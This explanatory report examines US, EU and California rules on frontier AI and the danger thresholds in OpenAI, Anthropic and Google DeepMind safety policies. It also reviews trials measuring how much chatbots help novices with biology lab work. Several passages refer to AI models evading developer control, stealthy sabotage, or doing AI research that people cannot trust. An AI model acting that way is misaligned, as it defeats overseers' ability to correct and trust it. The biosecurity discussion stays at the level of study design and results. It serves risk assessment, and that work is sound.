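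An earlier draft asked for 90 days, and Trump called off the signing because he feared the country would lose its lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period may well have won more cooperation, but it leaves less time to gather evidence. Theo Bearman, an expert quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

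### Why cyber alone, and what that leaves out

Cyber is a practical place to begin because the NSA employs professional hackers and hacking tests often have clear results. Early access also lets defenders repair the flaws a model finds before attackers get the same model. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. So a model labeled dangerous can also be one that defenders should have. The Congressional Research Service compares this to the treatment of lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses.

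Because the order focuses on cyber capabilities, it could exclude a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen but is bad at hacking. Bearman calls this focus understandable but wants the NSA to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to do AI research autonomously. O'Brien also points to models that a company never intends to release, which a voluntary scheme built around release could miss.

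Even the cyber test is hard for outsiders to judge. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that outsiders cannot see how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Export rules have long used a compromise. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that they have published limits such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies knew their obligations, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A public compute or capability screen could do the same for AI, and would return compute to the limited role it had in 2023.

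Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a less suspicious explanation, that the government has few mature methods to hide. If so, publishing them would do little harm.

### What the government had tested by December 2026

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers the next day that it would exclude open-weight models. A developer can't recall these models after release, so testing beforehand would seem to matter most for them. The administration wants American open models to become the world's standard.

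Three weeks later the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He didn't name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the programme covers among the unknowns. As far as public reporting shows, by early December no official had named a covered frontier model or published a result from the classified tests.

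The tests and restrictions on record came about in other ways. An official says in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that Mythos found weaknesses in classified government systems within hours during an exercise with American intelligence agencies, though finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it. On June 12 the government used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with more restrictions. Anthropic switched both off for every customer for nineteen days. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners for about two weeks.

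The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these events amount to licensing under another name. The argument has some force, because a company that has just seen a rival's product disappear has good reason to agree to requests. But export controls are a separate power that the June order neither created nor expanded, and it isn't known what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

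The Anthropic directive also differs from both orders in identifying dangerous users by nationality, which is easy to write into a rule but is a poor guide to intent. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the directive. They made a marginal-risk argument that it removed a good defensive tool and that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

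In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord whose internal controls cover biological, chemical and cyber threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord promises to narrow the gap in the June order but has not yet done so in practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls a month later.

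A new statutory definition may follow. An order signed the same day as the accord directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of the new term by late November. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that only Congress can enact a statutory definition, and that the proposal may never become public.

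### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can contest the classification with evidence, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it.

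The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyber offence, the Code covers both lower barriers for malicious actors and greater damage by already capable ones. It therefore covers misuse by the virologist whom the first American example left out.

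California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The casualty figure is far below the millions of deaths in Chin's description of a catastrophe. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish the thresholds they set for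 themselves.

| | Which models | Which dangers | Who directs the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (repealed) | Large and general; reports due above 10^26 operations | Weapons, cyber, evasion of control, others like them | Non-experts, for weapons only |
| Order 14409 | Those the NSA designates | Cyber | Not stated |
| EU AI Act and Code | General-purpose; presumed above 10^25 operations | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Malicious actors, skilled or not; the model, in loss of control |
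| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in one incident | Anyone given expert-level weapons help; otherwise the model |

Llama 3.1 was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Of the four sets of rules, only the European ones explicitly list manipulation, so a model that swayed millions of voters without killing anyone or breaking into anything would be a concern under the European rules and probably under none of the others.

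California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of that use and send summaries to the state's emergency office, whereas the European duties apply to models on the European market. SB 53 also accounts for marginal risk by excluding from its definition information that is already public in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't excuse a chatbot's dangerous answer by showing that another chatbot already gives it.

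SB 53's cyber clause applies only to a model acting without meaningful oversight. If a gang directs each step of a model's attack and causes $2 billion in damage, the clause doesn't apply, although the NSA's test could have revealed the model's skill beforehand. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would also cost $2 billion, but no single incident would come near SB 53's damage threshold. Order 14409 can cover a small model that hacks exceptionally well, whatever its training compute, as long as the developer keeps the weights closed.

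None of the other three replaces one provision of the repealed order. The order set a limit of 10^23 operations for biology models, so it would have required a report on a specialised model trained on genetic sequences with a hundredth of the compute that triggers SB 53. Such a model is too narrow to count as general-purpose in Europe, too small to be covered in California, and has no cyber skills for the NSA to test.

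## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set danger thresholds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic published the first company policy with such thresholds in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one by the end of 2025.

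Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By early December it had apparently not published a replacement, although its practice had changed. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a risk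 is acceptably low.

### The thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

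In the table, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's package of filters, access controls, tests for ways around the filters, and protection of the model weights. Google takes its numbered security levels from a RAND scale for protecting weights. Level 2+ is aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, while level 4 would protect against theft by states.

| Field and level | Capability | Actor named | Safeguard triggered |
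|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | | | |
| OpenAI High | Meaningful help with creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Novice with a basic technical background | Misuse safeguards before release; protection of the weights |
| OpenAI Critical | Help with a highly dangerous new threat, or production of a threat with no human involved | Expert, or the model alone | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
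| Anthropic CB-1 | Significant help with making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could cause catastrophe | People with a basic technical background | ASL-3 |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replacement of the rare specialists needed for a new weapon | Well-resourced team | At least ASL-3, for a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers |
| Google Tracked (also nuclear and radiological) | Help that creates a material risk of significant harm | Low to medium resourced actors | Risk assessment and proportionate safeguards |
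| Google Critical (also nuclear and radiological) | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Low to medium resourced actors | Safety case before release; security level 2+ |
| **Cyber** | | | |
| OpenAI High | Automation of whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or of finding and exploiting useful flaws | None | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
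| OpenAI Critical | Working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from a general goal | None; the model needs little or no human help | Halt, as for biology |
| Google Critical | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | Safety case before release; security level 2+ |
| **Manipulation** | | | |
| Google Critical (exploratory) | Systematic and substantial changes to people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | None | Safety case before release; security level 2+ |
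| **AI research** | | | |
| OpenAI High | As useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's researchers | Protection of the weights |
| OpenAI Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | None | Halt, as for biology |
| Anthropic | Replacement of all its research staff at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress | None | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review |
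| Google acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | None | Safety case; security level 3 |
| Google automation | Replacement of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | None | Safety case; security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
| **Loss of control** | | | |
| Anthropic | Enough access, autonomy and stealth for sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier | The AI system | Published account of capabilities, tendencies and monitoring |
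| Google Tracked | Enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out serious harm to human control | The AI system | Periodic risk assessments; more monitoring if needed |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold in this policy, although its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but the February 2026 rewrite removed them without explanation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, suggests that Anthropic may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy reserves that word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, which is a much higher bar than SB 53's 50 casualties. Anthropic covers cyber risk in a separate document on legal compliance.

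Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies with a threshold for manipulation. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating manipulation as a critical risk.

### From a threat to a test

Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. It then defines each Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways.

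A man with a biology degree who wants to grow a known pathogen might have read the published papers but keep failing because he has no experienced colleague to help him work out what went wrong. A model that can work out why an experiment failed would remove that obstacle, so a threshold for this scenario should be based on the model's ability to troubleshoot rather than on how many facts about viruses it can recite.

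A company can't let someone try to make a weapon to see whether its model helps, so it needs a substitute test. It might give the model written problems about failed experiments, or compare how well novices do harmless laboratory work with and without the model.

The last step is to add a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80, models gain 4 points a month and full assessments happen every three months. An alert threshold of 68 would leave just enough room for three months of progress, but if the pace doubled, the threshold would have to drop to 56.

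Each of these steps requires judgement. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, and reasonable people can disagree about how to apply several of those criteria. A team may also pick the wrong bottleneck. If the man's real problem is clumsy hands, a model could get a perfect score on the written test without helping him much.

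Low scores can also mislead, because testers may not have got the model's best performance. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of changes to the policy that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic's first policy also specified a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. A year later the company replaced this figure with a general requirement, because it could not predict the margin with confidence.

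Even after an alert, the company must decide how to respond. Google may strengthen its safeguards or, if it considers the model still far from dangerous, change the point at which the alert triggers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

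### Why novices usually come before experts

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both set a lower threshold for helping novices and a higher one for helping experts. A model can help a novice by explaining what thousands of trained people already know and have written down. An expert already knows all that, so the model has to supply something that very few people, if any, know. General-purpose models should therefore reach the novice threshold first.

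Anthropic's expert threshold, CB-2, concerns a team that has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best universities, but lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the work. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place from the design to the release of a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023.

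The order of the levels reflects difficulty and is a poor guide to which group would do more harm, since a few experts with deadlier weapons could cause more deaths than many novices. The order also might not always hold, because a specialised design program that only a trained biologist could operate would help experts before novices. According to a comparison in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's Critical level for cyber covers both a low-skilled attacker who can exploit major flaws and an expert with new ways into hardened targets.

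### Why AI research is on the list

The companies list skill at AI research, which does no direct harm, because it could help models reach every other threshold sooner. Anthropic warns that all the other threats could then develop very quickly, and the safety margin in the example above would no longer be wide enough. Google also worries that a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen research model to build more capable ones, with dangerous abilities that the stolen model lacked. Once models are this good at research, they might also be doing much of the research that people rely on to judge whether AI systems are safe.

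Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for the acceleration of AI progress, and Google gives no figure. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, meaning two years' worth of progress at the normal rate in one year. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

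A company can use its own work as evidence of how much a model speeds up AI research. Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into this than it does, so its own rate of progress is a useful measure. With weapons, however, it assumes that attackers may try much harder than its testers to get help from a model.

Anthropic has still had trouble with the definition, which it changed in February, April and July 2026. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI does much of the research but overall progress is steady or slowing, because the company wants to detect runaway acceleration. But a developer that depends heavily on its models for research faces the problem of whether it can trust them, however fast progress is. Anthropic leaves that problem to its separate threshold for sabotage.

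### Declaring a threshold as a precaution

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical and was still testing it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025, and Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that year without first establishing that the model needed them.

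Companies act this way because their tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task, despite a serious effort to get its best performance, it probably can't do the hard version. If it passes, the company loses that evidence of safety but still doesn't know whether the model could help in a real attack. Finding out could take months, and some of the experiments would be too dangerous to run.

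Meanwhile, the company has to treat the model as either dangerous or safe. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one. Restricting the model would then do less harm on average if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. So a company could be right to restrict a model that it is fairly sure is harmless.

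Precaution also has drawbacks. Filters block honest biologists and security researchers, and the public learns less about a model's abilities from a "High" rating that may mean only that nobody could rule it out. Developers can also declare a threshold much more easily when the safeguards are ready than when the declaration would stop development. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare the higher thresholds, because they would have required very costly safeguards or a pause.

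In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold then in force, which was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Anthropic did not take the precaution of declaring the threshold reached, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was much of what the threshold would have required.

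### Vague limits, missing attackers and moving baselines

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the policies often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A measurable limit would set a maximum probability for a given harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

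The scores reflect whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Some of the same researchers had developed the scoring criteria in earlier work, and both Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% in the evaluation, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness.

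Many thresholds also don't specify an attacker. Zhang found this across the industry, and none of the three cyber thresholds in the table above specifies one. Magic, a small AI developer, is more precise. It sets one of its thresholds at the point where a malicious person as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester can use that description to choose participants, whereas Google's "sufficient uplift" leaves open whether to give the model to students or professionals. The number of people with a motive and access to the model would still affect the risk even if, as OpenAI could argue, skill matters less when a model attacks without human help.

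A third dispute is over the baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 uses the AI available in 2023, and Google's misuse thresholds assume no generative AI at all. A rival's release of a better model doesn't change these baselines, but it can change how a company responds when a threshold is reached. Google may accept a release partly because a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, though it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival.

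Under such rules, companies count only the marginal risk of a release. This makes sense for each company alone, but it lets the baseline drift. If one company weakens its filters because a second has weak ones, the second can later cite the first to justify its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards decline across the industry. Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what rivals already make possible. When the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report justifying it.

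### A probability model in place of a single limit

Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative even when the quantities are uncertain, and they propose using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those that depend on it and a probability for every combination. Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The network would combine tests of the AI model with evidence about attackers and defences.

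A simplified example has two unknowns: whether a model can tailor messages to victims, and whether the target company has a new email filter. The invented figures below give the chance that a phishing campaign succeeds.

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model tailors messages well | 20% | 8% |
| Model tailors messages badly | 6% | 2% |

If the model has a 60% chance of tailoring messages well and half of companies have the new filter, a campaign has a 10% chance of success. If a new test proves that the model can tailor messages well, that chance rises to 14%. A developer with a limit of 12% would then have to act. It could, for example, help every company install the filter, which would lower the chance to 8%. The network can also be used to estimate the model's ability from a campaign's outcome. If a campaign succeeded before anyone had run the test, the chance that the model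 tailors messages well would rise from 60% to 84%.

This method shows the attacker, the defences and the assumptions, so critics can challenge each number. It doesn't produce the 12% limit, which depends on how much harm people are willing to accept. Experts would also have to estimate many of the probabilities, as in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge important limitations and don't offer a definitive threshold.

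The companies defend flexible wording on practical grounds. Anthropic says that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. It also found that listing exact safeguards for future models was too rigid. Google says it can't always foresee which protections will suit models more advanced than today's, and that some subjective analysis is needed because the science is young. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, but object that outsiders then can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments. A company could meet both concerns by fixing the amount of risk it will accept and leaving the tests and safeguards open to change.

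### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the strongest promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place, which implied a pause if they were late.

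Anthropic now argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain ASL-3. It had also committed to securing more capable models against theft by states, but now lists that among its recommendations for the industry.

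Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but concedes that people could easily have thought they were binding.

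Anthropic still commits to delay development in two situations, both limited to models that reach its AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic must delay until Anthropic's own protections are as good. Neither commitment applies to a model that has reached only CB-1 or CB-2, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

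Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They still think it makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and they fear other companies will use it as an excuse. But they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it considers its models' risks justified, although Anthropic largely assesses itself.

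In the rewrite, Anthropic kept only protections it had already built and dropped a promise that could have made it fall behind the other leading developers. That suggests thresholds bind a company most reliably when complying doesn't threaten its competitive position. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, which is some evidence that thresholds can also constrain a company when complying slows its work. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the added urgency to both Astra's possible Critical level and the attack on Hugging Face, so the threshold was only part of the reason.

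OpenAI was also partly improvising. Its framework called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A critical 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not worked out what those safeguards would be.

California's SB 53 adds only modest pressure. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. OpenAI has designated a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the law, and Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments apart from its scaling policy. A company might therefore break its voluntary policy without breaking the law. Anthropic can also amend its scaling policy with its board's approval, and must publish the new version no later than the day it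 takes effect.

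## Biological weapons and how much AI helps novices and experts

OpenAI and Anthropic both set their first biological threshold at the point where a model gives meaningful help to someone with only a basic technical background. Whether a model has reached that point depends on what such a person lacks. Besides information, a biological weapon requires laboratory skill, materials, and the means to produce enough of the agent and deliver it.

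The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It did its worst damage with a chemical, the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### What text can supply

A chatbot mostly produces text, so it can lower the knowledge barrier more directly than the other barriers. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests models for AI companies, found that one chatbot volunteered steps in a hypothetical attack that he had not thought to ask about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reply that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. The information may well be public, but a novice doesn't know which of many thousands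 of papers matter. Anyone who finds and explains the right ones has helped him.

The table gives a rough judgement of what a system that only writes text could change.

| Barrier | For a novice | For an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A lot: it finds, sorts and explains published work | Some, mostly outside the expert's own speciality |
| Laboratory skill | Some: it can explain a technique or suggest why an attempt failed, but practice takes time | Some: trained hands can use a good suggestion at once |
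| Materials | Some help with planning, but cost and suppliers' checks remain | Little: many experts already have lawful access |
| Scale | Little: the work needs equipment and experience | Some engineering advice |
| Delivery | Little: a novice can't tell a good idea from a bad one | Some advice from other fields |

Much of laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times. If she is right, a novice could get everything in the literature from a model and still be unable to do the work.

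### Planning exercises and question tests

The first experiments evaluated plans, which are cheaper and safer to test than laboratory work. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others also with language models from the summer of 2023. The plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over using the internet alone, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Both tests used models that are now several generations old.

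Scores on written tests then rose quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, above the experts' average but only about half of what the best models scored alone. The novices may have used weaker models, but some of the gap probably comes from people asking poor questions or doubting good answers.

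### The Active Site trial

The largest test in a real laboratory is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with misuse filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

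Participants came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together imitated building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They had safety training, a short course in using AI, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructions for the tasks and no teacher. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

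The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

On smaller measures the AI group did somewhat better. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

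### What the interval permits

The main result is based on only nine people who succeeded, and two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

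Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed rates were much lower, and at those rates they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" can easily mislead, because a trial this size would probably have missed a worrying difference.

They later pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are sound, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that range.

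This interval includes 1, which would mean that AI had no effect, as well as 1.5 and 2, so the trial did not establish whether AI helped. The estimated chance of some benefit was 85.5%. The interval makes a large effect, such as a fivefold or tenfold gain, unlikely for the models and people in the trial. Some of the fears about chatbots and novices depend on an effect of that size. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a test they had committed to in advance.

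The 1.42 figure also applies to one laboratory task. For completing the core tasks, the model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Neither figure measures how much AI increases the chance of a successful attack. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and nobody tested delivery or production at scale.

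A ratio also leaves out the starting probability. If a novice working alone had a 1 in 100,000 chance of building a weapon, a 1.42-fold increase would make it 1.42 in 100,000. Whether that matters depends on how many novices try and how many people they could kill.

### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

Many readers took the trial as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public, and some of the findings support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows the movements. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight.

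For one task, participants had to choose the right ingredients before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many of the 56 had also ordered wrong ingredients and then used those instead. Only 29 had used the right ingredients and method in their last attempt, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given the others incorrect advice.

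The cause of failure matters for predicting how much newer models will help. People still need weeks or years to develop hands-on skill, but a developer can correct a model's errors in its next release. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, which is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial is repeated. The size of the increase will be a guess until novices use those models in a laboratory.

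### Trials with newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. One obstacle is the time such trials take. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says in-depth studies often don't fit into companies' release schedules. Newer models may have replaced the tested ones by the time the results are published.

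Planning studies are quicker to run. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios, with or without help from an unreleased frontier model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The study counted the model as providing "material uplift" only if it improved plans by a statistically significant margin of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people used it from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

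Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The experts still rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. So a model can explain a subject very well without making a novice's plan much better. However, the standard is strict, because a model that greatly helped people who started from scratch but did nothing for those revising a plan would not meet it. Amazon added training and filters to address the radiological result, and the model stayed below the limits when the researchers retested it.

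The other recent trial is Reflection's small comparison of Beam with Kimi K3. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, and participants using Beam scored lower than those using Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are at an early stage.

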